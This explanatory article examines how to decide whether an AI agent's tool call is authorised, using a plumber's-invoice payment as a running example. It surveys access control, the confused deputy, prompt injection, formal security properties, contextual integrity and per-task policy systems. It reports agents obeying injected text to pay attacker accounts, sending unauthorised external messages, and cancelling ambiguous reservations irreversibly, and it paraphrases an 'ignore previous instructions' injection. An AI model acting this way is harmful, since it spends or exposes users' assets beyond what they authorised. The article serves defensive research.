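# What counts as the relevant context when deciding whether an AI agent's action is permitted

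## Why is it not enough to know who is asking?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Its tools may search a mailbox, edit files, query a database or move money. Whoever runs an agent has to decide which of its actions to allow. A list of good and bad actions is not enough, because the same action can be proper in one situation and a security breach in another. *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the email contains, whether the owner wants to clear out junk or get rid of something sensitive, and whether the address is for work or private use.

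Computer security systems have mostly decided whether to allow a request by checking who is making it and what that party may do. Agents still need that check, but it leaves out much of what *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the execution context, which is everything about the situation that bears on whether a proposed action is authorized.

### From a request to a tool call

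Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Pay the plumber's invoice that came by email." The model only produces text, so it cannot make the payment itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it and either requests another tool or finishes. A tool call is one concrete action together with its arguments.

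For the invoice, the cycle might run three times. The model first searches the mailbox for messages from the plumber. It then opens the right one, which adds the message's text, including an amount and a bank account number, to the conversation. Finally, it proposes to send £240 to the account ending 7731. The user typed neither figure; both came from an email that somebody else wrote.

The ordinary software around the model is the harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, define it as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment. Since the model can act only through this layer, it is the natural place to stop a tool call. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a harness may apply before a tool runs: permission checks, policy rules, validation of the arguments, or a pause for a person to approve. (For a few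 tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the developer's code usually learns of it afterwards.)

Permission settings commonly sort actions into those that run automatically, those that need the user's approval and those that the harness prohibits. Gertler and colleagues distinguish these settings from the sandbox, which limits the files, networks and processes that the agent can reach. Either can fail without the other, so a process can stay inside an intact sandbox and still do something that nobody authorised. For example, a sandbox that lets the assistant reach only the bank does not determine which payments the assistant should make.

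### How computers have decided access

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether to grant it. Most systems build authorisation from a few old ideas.

An access list names who may use each resource. The user is on the list for the bank account, and the assistant in effect has the same access because it logs in with the user's credentials. Roles attach permissions to jobs instead of people, so anyone who works as an accounts clerk may pay invoices. Attribute-based rules generalise both lists and roles. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in a guide for US federal agencies, describe rules that evaluate properties of the requester, the resource, the operation and, in some cases, the surroundings. A firm could use such rules to allow payments only on weekdays, from the office, on a registered laptop. Under the principle of least privilege, every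 program and every user should be given only the rights that the job needs. An assistant that only summarises invoices should therefore have no payment tool.

All of these check whether this identity may use this tool, here and now. The plumber's payment passes because the user is on the list and has the right role, the laptop is the usual one, it is Tuesday afternoon, and an assistant that pays bills needs a payment tool. None of these checks covers the reason for the call. Attribute rules come closest, because whoever writes them could add "purpose" as an attribute. But something would then have to fill in the purpose of every call, and the only places to find it are the user's sentence and the model's reading of that sentence.

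The tokens that web applications use have the same gap. Under OAuth, the usual standard for letting an application act on an account without the password, a token carries scopes such as permission to send email. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that such scopes do not encode the task, the recipient or the chain through which authority reached the agent. They point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. That authority is delegated, meaning granted with a scope and limits, by a principal, a person or organisation with the standing to authorise the action. When a user writes one casual sentence to an assistant, the model has to infer most of the scope and limits.

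For a long time, knowing who was asking was often enough, because identity was a fair guide to purpose. Surapani and colleagues describe a conventional service account as running a stable program against predefined resources. If the payroll program requests a transfer, the transfer is for wages. Bagdasaryan similarly argues that handwritten policies and confirmation prompts, such as smartphone permissions, were imperfect but sufficient while software had limited agency in limited contexts. But a general assistant pays plumbers, answers letters and deletes files under one identity, so its identity is almost no guide to the purpose of any one action.

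### The confused deputy

Even with conventional programs, identity was not always a reliable guide to purpose. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story about events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It stored these in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had a licence to write in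 SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

The checks had correctly established that the request came from the compiler and that the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write output into other directories, but customers had good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write output into SYSX, but the programmers wrote the code before that directory name existed, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the staff would keep adding more. The code had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its licence to write in SYSX. Meanwhile, the operating system's rules for opening a file had grown until one statement of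 them took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's rights while it ran, and the licence gave it rights over SYSX. He wrote that "the compiler serves two masters", and its request to open a file didn't specify which of them it was acting for.

Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. But some applications turned out to need more than two, and some authorities did not concern files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to give, so the trick fails without any further check.

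This works because the party who specifies the file is also the party whose rights are at issue. In the invoice task, the user has the right to spend the money, but the email specifies the account, and the user may never have looked at the account number.

### Prompt injection

A language model in the compiler's place is far easier to confuse. Hardy's customer could slip in a file name, while an agent reads whole emails and web pages, and any sentence in them can affect what it does next. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and that text leads the agent to act for someone other than its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), gives the example of a system that scores CVs for recruiters. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions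 and approve the candidate for interview.

The name recalls SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can rule that out with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from typed text. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and he advises designers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

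Not every instruction in incoming material is an attack, though. Siu and colleagues criticise a widely used definition on this ground, arguing that a prompt in an email or document may be legitimate if it comes from an authorised source and fits the task. An invoice, for example, is close to an instruction, since it requests a certain sum in a certain account by a certain date. A filter that removed all requests from the mail would also remove invoices that the user wants the assistant to act on.

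When an injection succeeds, all the credentials are valid. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this confused deputy problem for agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with attacks hidden in them, includes a case much like the plumber's invoice. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill's text contains an instruction to send $50 to a certain account first. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reproduces two runs of this case, both covered by the same permissions. In one, the agent read the bill and sent the $50. In the other, it identified the message as a likely injection and asked the user whom it should pay.

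Common harness software does little about this on its own. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All of them let the developer choose which tools the agent gets, but by default none checks the values in a call, such as the account receiving the money, against a policy before running it. A demonstration on a mock payment system replaced a hijacked model with a fixed output, a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, but ScopeGate, a checker Mellafe Zuvic built, refused it because the attacker's account was not on a list the operator had drawn up beforehand.

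Real models vary widely in how often they would propose such a call. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, fifteen flagship models in 19%, and one of the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. The test ran in a sandbox, so it measures how easily the injected text misleads the models, not how much money would be lost.

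A fixed list of verified accounts helps whether or not the attack has fooled the model. But a plumber the user has just hired won't be on the list, so the checker would refuse a payment that the user asked for. Once the plumber has been added, the list can't help decide whether the user wants a particular payment to the plumber.

### One call, four situations

Take the moment when the model proposes to send £240 to the account ending 7731. The harness has the name of the tool, the two arguments and the user's credentials. Quite different events could have led up to this call:

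- **The requested payment.** The user asked the assistant to pay the invoice. The plumber charged £240, and the account is the plumber's.
- **The altered account.** The user made the same request and the plumber charged the same sum, but a fraudster altered the account number in the email. The account ending 7731 is the fraudster's.
- **The second payment.** The assistant has already paid the invoice, as the user asked. Further down, the email contains a request for another £240 to the account ending 7731, and the model is now acting on that.
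- **The 3 a.m. payment.** The user is asleep and has typed nothing. A scheduled job, which the user set up some weeks ago, has gone through the mailbox and found the invoice.

The identity, the tool and even the arguments are the same each time, so an access list, a role or a token's scope must lead to the same decision. An attribute rule could block the 3 a.m. payment based on the time of day, but it would also block every night-time payment the user had scheduled.

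Whether the requested payment is permitted depends on what the user said and whether that brief instruction covers this amount and this payee. When the account number has been altered, the user's words still fit the payment, and what matters is where the number came from. The second payment depends on whether the user's instruction or the one in the email triggered the call. At 3 a.m., the difficulty is that nobody is there to approve the action and the user gave consent several weeks ago.

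## What would a complete description of the context contain?

The tool call alone doesn't distinguish the four payments to the account ending 7731. Two well-developed proposals describe what other information a harness would need. In the first, from computer security, Siu and colleagues, whose framework supplied the term "execution context", list the records and judgements that a check would need before every action. The second is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum developed to explain why people can properly share a piece of information in one setting and not in another.

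Many actions besides deleting an email can be either proper or a breach. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, a position paper, Siu, He and colleagues (July 2026) looked at the 45 tasks that attackers try to plant in AgentDojo and in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. One author came up with an innocent reason for requesting each task. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is an attack in AgentDojo, but a tenant might request it when a new company takes over the building. Since the author made up the reasons, the exercise can't show how common such requests are.

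### Six records and five judgements

In their March paper, Siu and colleagues describe the context as a tuple, an ordered list with six entries. Most entries have a subscript $t$ for the current step, because the agent's situation changes as it works.

| Entry | In the invoice task |
|---|---|
| User prompt, $p$ | "Pay the plumber's invoice that came by email" |
| Trajectory, $Tr_{t-1}$: the agent's actions so far and their results | The mailbox search, the opened email and its text |
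| Memory, $M_t$: what the agent has stored | Perhaps a note of the plumber's usual account |
| Environment state, $E_t$ | The bank balance, and whether the invoice is still unpaid |
| Authenticated sources, $S_{auth,t}$: who may instruct the agent | The user, but not the sender of an email |
| Permission graph, $R$: whose data may go where | Whether text from the mailbox may reach the bank |

These records still need interpretation, which Siu and colleagues assign to five oracle functions. In computer science, an oracle is a function that theorists assume always returns the right answer, without specifying how to compute it.

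- $H_p$ reads the user's prompt and returns the objective, $o_0$. Here that is to settle the plumber's invoice.
- $H_{Tr}$ returns 1 if the trajectory so far serves the objective, and 0 if it doesn't.
- $H_a$ returns 1 if the proposed action serves the objective, given the trajectory.
- $I$ picks out the inputs that acted as instructions for the action.
- $L$ names the source or sources of each input.

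Real systems can only approximate these functions, for example by asking a second language model whether an action fits the task. Finding out which input caused an action is itself an open research problem.

Siu and colleagues use the oracles to define four security properties, which they illustrate with a cooking assistant. Task alignment concerns the agent's overall goal. The objective must belong to $O$, the set of objectives the agent may pursue, and the agent must stick to it throughout the trajectory. An assistant told to order ingredients loses task alignment if it starts browsing cookware and adds a skillet to the basket because the recipe recommends one. Action alignment concerns a single step. An assistant asked for recipe ideas violates it by switching on the microphone to listen for mentions of food, because the request didn't cover recording anyone, even though the assistant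 is still working on recipes.

Source authorisation means the agent follows instructions only from authorised sources. Data isolation means information moves only where the permission graph allows. An assistant that mentions one user's grocery budget to another user violates data isolation.

An action $a_t$ is secure in the context $C_t$ if it passes all of these tests. With the notation slightly simplified, the combined formula is:

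$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{secure}(a_t, C_t) \iff\; & o_0 \in O \;\land\; H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(task)}\\
\land\; & H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(action)}\\
\land\; & \forall s \in L(\text{instructions}):\; s \in S_{auth,t} \,\lor\, H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(source)}\\
\land\; & \forall s \in L(\text{arguments}),\, \forall s' \in \text{destinations}:\; (s, s') \in R && \text{(isolation)}
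\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or", and $\forall$ means "for every". The source line therefore requires that every source of an instruction be authenticated, or that the action serve the objective.

### The source clause excludes nothing

The source line includes the "or" because users often want an agent to follow outside material. If a user tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe includes the step "bake at 350°F", setting the oven to that temperature serves the user's objective. The formula therefore allows the action, even though the website has no authority over the agent.

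Siu and colleagues contrast this with a case they call a violation. The user tells the assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876". The assistant pays with that method, but Siu and colleagues hold that only the user may choose how to pay. They say the action passes the other two tests, because the trajectory is still about ordering dinner and completing a purchase with a specified payment method serves that objective. They use the case to show why the source test is necessary.

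With those values, though, the formula permits the order. $H_a$ equals 1, so the action line holds. The source line requires either an authenticated source or $H_a$ to equal 1, so it holds too, whoever wrote the instruction. The source line can fail only when $H_a$ is 0, and the action line fails then too. Deleting the source line would never change a decision, because "A and (B or A)" is logically equivalent to "A".

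Under the isolation line, $R$ could forbid the recipe site's text from reaching the shop's checkout, but this would also block the list of ingredients, which comes from the same site and goes to the same shop. To let the ingredients through and stop the other text, the graph would need a separate destination for each field of the order, and the isolation test would then be checking what the source test is meant to check.

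In the invoice example, the formula allows the requested payment and blocks the second one, provided $H_a$ accounts for the fact that an invoice needs paying only once. $H_a$ cannot distinguish the payment to the altered account from the requested payment if the fraudster changed the digits before the email arrived. It takes the action, the trajectory and the objective as inputs, and all three are the same in both cases, so it must return the same answer. $L$ could distinguish the cases if it could identify the fraudster as the source of the digits, but the source line would not use that result. Only the isolation line could use it, and only if somebody had already entered the plumber in the permission graph.

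How much this matters depends on how well the action test works alone. Siu and colleagues read earlier results from AgentDojo as support for checks that come close to $H_a$. Two defenses they put in that group, an injection detector and a tool filter, cut the attack success rate by 86% and 88%. Marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's prompt, which they class as approximating only $I$ or $L$, cut it by at most 28%. It is hard to conclude much from this comparison, because an injection detector scans incoming text for planted instructions, and elsewhere in the paper they class such scanners as source checks. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

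### What a repair would need

The July position paper keeps the four properties but describes them in words instead of with the formula. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), from September, also describes them in words. In the July version, an agent violates source authorisation whenever it acts on a command from a source that the deployer has not authorised, even if the action serves the task. This definition gives the intended answer about the payment method.

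However, Siu and colleagues do not discuss there what happens when the user tells the agent to follow outside content, so the oven temperature and the invoice become problems again. They could reply that a temperature or an account number is information, not a command. That reply is difficult because in their March paper they count an input as an instruction if it caused an action, which makes the plumber's account number an instruction. They acknowledge in that paper that the definition forces a yes or no on something that comes in degrees.

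The July paper also changes the test for action alignment. In March, an action had to serve the objective in the user's prompt, but now it has to serve the agent's current objective. If planted text has persuaded an agent to delete files, deleting one passes this test but fails source authorisation and task alignment. This makes an independent source test more important.

A working source clause needs an exception that can fail even when the action serves the task. One way to get it is to ask which choices the user handed over, and to whom. Let $D(p)$ be the set of pairs $(s, k)$ such that the prompt $p$ lets source $s$ decide part $k$ of the action. The clause would then read:

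$$\forall k \text{ in } a_t,\; \forall s \in L(k):\; s \in S_{auth,t} \,\lor\, (s, k) \in D(p)$$

"Follow this recipe" lets the website decide the ingredients and the temperature, but not the payment method. "Pay the plumber's invoice" lets the plumber decide the amount, within reason, and probably the account. A complete description would pair each part of the action with the source allowed to decide it. Here it has to name the plumber as the source, not just "the email", since a fraudster's account number can also arrive by email. Whether to make the tool call at all should count as a part of the action too. Otherwise an email could start a payment the user never asked for, provided the user would have accepted each of its arguments.

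For this repair, the harness would need the source of each argument, not just a general record of what the agent has read. It would also need a way to work out how much the user's sentence delegates. $H_p$ can't provide that, because it returns an objective without specifying who may fill in the details.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory is more useful for working out who may decide what, although she developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to address surveillance in public places, for example through cameras and shopper cards. The leading theories of privacy handled such surveillance badly. Many people object to a system that records where they walk, but if privacy means keeping secrets, somebody who walks down a street in view of everyone has no privacy to lose.

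Her answer was that every social setting has norms about information, and that surveillance violates privacy when it breaks them. The traditional split between public and private data does not determine whether a violation has occurred. In 2004 she described two kinds of norm, norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution, which govern how that information may be passed on. Zimmer (2005) gives the example in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a physical condition, but not about a salary.

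The five parameters that people now associate with the theory come from its later form. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes an information flow by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), information type, and transmission principle (the condition under which the information flows). Consent is a familiar transmission principle, but there are many others, such as confidentiality, legal duty and sale.

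Nissenbaum argues that a description is ambiguous unless all five parameters have a value, and she cites survey experiments in which people interpreted incomplete descriptions differently. Specifying the parameters can show, for example, how a street camera differs from a passer-by. People on the street can normally see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through the camera. Defenders of the camera may miss this difference when they say that any passer-by could see the same people.

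A flow that breaks an established norm is suspect but not automatically wrong, since a new practice may be better than the old one. Nissenbaum asks evaluators to consider who gains and loses, then ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the setting. If patients fear that their records will reach employers, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine.

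#### From disclosing information to taking action

The first researchers to apply the theory to language-model agents used it to decide what an agent may disclose. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) studied an assistant that holds a user's personal data and talks to outside parties, for example to book a restaurant. An outsider could change the apparent context, say by claiming that an alien invasion required the user's details. One such message to an assistant built on Gemini Ultra cut the share of private data it protected from 94% to 45%. In the paper's proposed design, a separate model selects the data the task needs before the conversation starts, and the model that talks to the outsider receives only that data. This design protected 97% of the private data.

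A payment also discloses information, but that is seldom the main worry about it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend the theory to the question of whether an agent should act. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The same five parameters then describe a visit to the doctor and the plumber's invoice:

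| Parameter | A medical check-up | The requested payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The user, with details from the plumber |
| Recipient | The doctor | The holder of the account ending 7731 |
| Subject | The patient | The user, whose money it is |
| Type | Medical data | A transfer of £240 |
| Transmission principle | For the check-up, in confidence | The user's instruction to pay this invoice |

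Each of the other three payments changes at least one entry. In the payment to the altered account, the recipient is a fraudster, although the agent cannot see this directly. In the second payment, the sender is whoever wrote the email, and the user's instruction no longer covers the transfer. In the 3 a.m. payment, the transmission principle is a standing consent from several weeks ago. These descriptions are more natural than the March formula's, particularly for the recipient, whom the formula treats only as a destination for data.

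After filling in the parameters, the agent has to judge whether the action is legitimate, including whether it serves the user and protects third parties. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can interfere with either stage, and that no fixed policy could stop all such attacks without blocking some genuine requests.

Agents can also go wrong when nobody is attacking them, because one message may contain several requests that need separate answers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 email threads in which a colleague asked an assistant for two things. The assistant's principal had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which was to message somebody outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the principal added that external messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.2 still sent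 it in 12% of the threads, and the other two models never did. The email behind the second payment has the same structure, with a genuine invoice at the top and another request further down. Checking only whether the email is legitimate would not distinguish between the two requests.

#### Objections to the theory and to its use

In *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that computer scientists use the terms of contextual integrity but leave out much of the theory. They reviewed nine earlier works on language models and found that eight replaced Nissenbaum's idea of privacy with something else, such as preventing leaks, obeying statutes or sharing as little as possible. One of the eight, AirGapAgent, treats a single task as the context, whereas Nissenbaum means a whole area of social life, such as medicine or education, with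 its own roles and values. It also replaces social norms with short directives such as "share information that can help with the task".

Bagdasarian and colleagues called the directives a simplification and left the full analysis of norms to later work. The objection applies less to the 2026 extension, which brings back the judgement about legitimacy. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also equate the transmission principle with what the user delegated, while Nissenbaum resists letting one person's control decide the matter, because others have interests too. The disagreement makes little difference in the invoice task, where the money is the user's, but it would matter more if the user told the assistant to forward a colleague's medical note.

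Other critics think the theory itself is too loose. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), lists several who say it doesn't give determinate results. One of them, James Rule, doubts that careful analysts with the same facts would reach the same conclusion. Diamantis adds that in court this looseness would favour companies that can afford to argue their side well. An agent faces a similar imbalance, since the sender of an email can argue for a payment at length while the user isn't there to reply. A harness also has to choose between yes, no and "ask the user" within seconds. The looseness is therefore a more serious problem for agents than for privacy scholars, for whom a structured argument may be enough.

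### What both accounts leave out

Neither account is complete, and Siu and colleagues say so about theirs. They derived the four properties from attacks in 87 papers and can't prove that the properties cover every attack. They mention one gap, in which an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later makes the whole repository readable by everyone. Each step may serve its task, but together they expose the file.

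The two accounts have different gaps. The six records include the history of the task, so a check could discover that the invoice has already been paid. The five parameters have no entry for history, so it has to be included in the transmission principle. A transmission principle can require the user's approval at the time, but the six records have no entry for whether the user is there to answer or how old the instruction is. Nissenbaum also reports a proposal by the computer scientist Anupam Datta to add a sixth parameter, for what the recipient will use the information for, and writes that she is increasingly persuaded. This parameter would help an agent because the plumber's account details could go to the bank for a single payment or for a monthly standing order, and the user asked only for the single payment.

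The omission that matters most in practice is the size of the effect and whether anyone can undo it. In the formula, size matters only if it takes an action beyond the task. In the July paper's example, an agent that has to free up storage deletes the production database, and the deletion fails the test because freeing up storage doesn't justify it. But if the invoice really is for £24,000, paying it serves the task as well as paying a £240 invoice would. Contextual integrity allows the possible loss to be considered when weighing people's interests, but none of its five parameters records it.

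With perfect oracles, this would hardly matter. An authorised payment would be fine at any size, and an unauthorised one would be wrong even for a penny. Real checks make mistakes, so the cost of a mistake should affect how sure a check needs to be. Let $q$ be the probability that the payment is unauthorised, $K$ the loss that nobody could recover, and $B$ the cost of wrongly stopping a good payment. On a simple expected-cost view, the harness should let the payment through only if

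$$qK < (1-q)B.$$

If $q$ is 1%, the expected loss on an irrecoverable £240 is £2.40, which may be less than the trouble of chasing an unpaid bill. On £24,000 it is £240, far more than the cost of a quick question to the user. If the bank can recall the transfer the next day, $K$ is smaller and the case for interrupting the user is weaker. Deployed systems already work roughly this way. Banks limit daily transfers, and coding agents commonly read files freely but ask before deleting them.

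## Does what the user said cover this action?

The request "Pay the plumber's invoice that came by email" gives no sum, account number or date. Most people would still agree that it covers sending the plumber £240 and does not cover paying off a credit card. Code can't apply that common sense, so either something has to turn the request into limits that a harness can check, or the agent has to work out where its permission ends.

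### A policy for one task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Lillian Tsai and Bagdasarian propose Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each request. It works in four steps:

1. When the user makes a request, Conseca gives it to a language model along with descriptions of the tools and some trusted context, meaning information that the developer doesn't expect an attacker to control. In the prototype this includes email addresses, file names, the user's name and the date.
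2. The model writes a policy. For each tool, the policy records whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. The developer can have the user approve the policy before work starts.
3. A separate model, the agent, works on the task. It may read emails and files that nobody has vetted.
4. Ordinary code compares every proposed tool call with the policy. It either runs the call or sends back a refusal with the reason, and the agent can then try something else.

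The policy model never reads the body of an email, so a sentence hidden in one can't loosen the policy. The sentence may still mislead the agent, but the harness will block any call outside the policy.

If the developer trusts the user's list of saved payees, the policy for the invoice might look like this:

| Tool | Allowed? | Condition on the arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | None | The agent has to find the invoice |
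| Send payment | Yes | Saved payee "Plumber", at most £500 | The user asked to pay a plumber's bill |
| Add payee | No | – | The task doesn't need a new payee |
| Send or delete email | No | – | The user asked only for a payment |

The £500 is a guess, because the real amount is in the email. The payee condition stops the payment to the altered account, but also stops a legitimate payment if the plumber is new or has changed banks. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the general problem, which also arises when a user tells the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The right policy then depends on text that the policy model must not see.

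This policy wouldn't stop the second payment either. The prototype's checker receives only the proposed command and the policy. It has no record of earlier calls, so another £240 payment to the same payee passes, as the first did.

The policy model can also make plain mistakes. Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example policy for a user, Alice, who wants the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy bans deletion and lets the agent write only to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. Its stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of colleagues, but the condition accepts any address that contains "@work.com", so bob@work.com.example.net would also pass. Conseca relies on experts to catch such mismatches.

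Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the prototype on a Linux assistant running Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model. They wrote 20 tasks that needed some judgement, such as backing up important files by email, and ran the set five times under each of four policies. They also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
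|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is too little to estimate an attack success rate, but it illustrates how Conseca can allow the forwarding under one request and refuse it under another, which a fixed policy can't do. The agent completed two fewer tasks out of 20 with Conseca, partly because the policy refused steps that the task didn't strictly need and the simple agent couldn't find another way.

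### Intent may narrow authority but never widen it

A model that reads requests will misread some of them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, limit the damage by separating three things that people tend to call "intent":

- **Expressed intent** is the request as the user stated it, in a channel that the system trusts.
- **Inferred intent** is what a classifier or parser takes the request to mean, perhaps one payment to the plumber for the invoiced sum.
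- **Authorised intent** is the part of the inferred intent that existing permissions also allow. If a firm caps its assistant's payments at £200, a £240 payment falls outside it, however clearly the user asked.

For a request $u$ and an application $a$, their rule is

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{session}}(u) \preceq \mathcal{P}_{\text{static}}(a),$$

where $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than". The policy for this session can remove permissions from the standing policy but can't add any. If a misleading request or a faulty classifier produces far too broad a reading, the agent still can't do more than its standing permissions allow.

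The system records its interpretation of the request in a certificate, which lists the kinds of action the user requested, the records those actions may touch, the largest permitted effect and an expiry time. Code uses the certificate first to hide tools the request doesn't require, and then to check the arguments of each call. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the check rejects an entry of 2350.

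Some requests need several certificates. In Zhu and Wang's example, a user wants to find duplicate records, look at them, and delete whichever one they approve. The first certificate covers only finding and showing the records, and the system issues another for deletion after the user picks a record. The invoice could work the same way, with a payment certificate issued only after the user confirms the amount and the account. The policy would then not need a guess like £500.

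In Zhu and Wang's design, a certificate can also expire as soon as its effect has happened. That would stop the second payment, because the £240 transfer would use up the permission. The prototype doesn't do this yet, and its certificates expire only after a set time.

However, the rule does not guarantee that the agent stays within the request. A certificate can be too broad and still fit inside the standing permissions, which are wide for a general assistant. In a small scripted test with seven attack or ambiguous tasks, an instruction in the prompt stopped none of the unsafe actions, hiding tools stopped five, and checking the arguments stopped all seven. But Zhu and Wang wrote the correct certificates for these tasks themselves, so the test measured enforcement but not how well requests are interpreted.

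Zhu and Wang then let real models write the certificates and plan the work in 306 trials. No unsafe action ran. But in 9% to 27% of the attack and mismatch tasks, the system accepted a draft of an action that the request didn't justify and held it for a reviewer. Tighter certificates would have removed these drafts, but the system would have completed substantially fewer tasks. They conclude that the precision of the certificates is the main remaining bottleneck.

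Users also change their instructions halfway through. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which permissions depend on which facts and instructions. When one of these changes, the system cancels only the permissions that depended on it. If the user allows up to £250 for the plumber and a corrected invoice arrives for £280, the system would keep the choice of plumber and ask the user to raise the limit. On airline and retail tasks with three models, the system improved both safety and task completion over existing guards. However, a developer must write the rules for each kind of task in advance.

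### What the request takes for granted

"The plumber's invoice" assumes that there is exactly one. If the mailbox holds two unpaid invoices from the plumber, the sentence doesn't settle which to pay, and a careful reading of it won't help. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, draw on presupposition theory, the branch of linguistics that studies what an utterance takes for granted. They call an action licensed if the agent has dealt with every claim behind it in one of three ways:

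$$a \text{ is licensed} \iff \forall \varphi \in \Pi(u):\; \underbrace{\sigma \subseteq \varphi}_{\text{settled}} \;\lor\; \underbrace{\varphi \in Q_a \cap V_a}_{\text{resolved}} \;\lor\; \underbrace{\varphi \in D_a}_{\text{disclosed}}$$

Here $\Pi(u)$ is the set of claims that the instruction $u$ relies on. Each claim $\varphi$ is the set of situations in which it is true, and $\sigma$ is the set of situations that fit what the agent has observed.

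- A claim is settled if it holds in every situation that fits the evidence. A search that lists all matching invoices and returns one settles the claim that there is only one.
- A claim is resolved if the agent raised it with the user as an open question ($Q_a$), and the user then decided it in favour of the action or explicitly authorised the action as it stood ($V_a$). Here the user might name the invoice to pay.
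- A claim is disclosed ($D_a$) if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The agent could pay one invoice and mention the other, provided the bank can still recall the transfer.

Whether a user's request covers an action depends heavily on what the agent's tools return. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 16 kinds of request, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and varied the search results. They tested 36 earlier agents and, separately, three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When the search returned two matching reservations, the agent should not have acted, because the cancellation was irreversible.

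| Matching reservations | What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One, with a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

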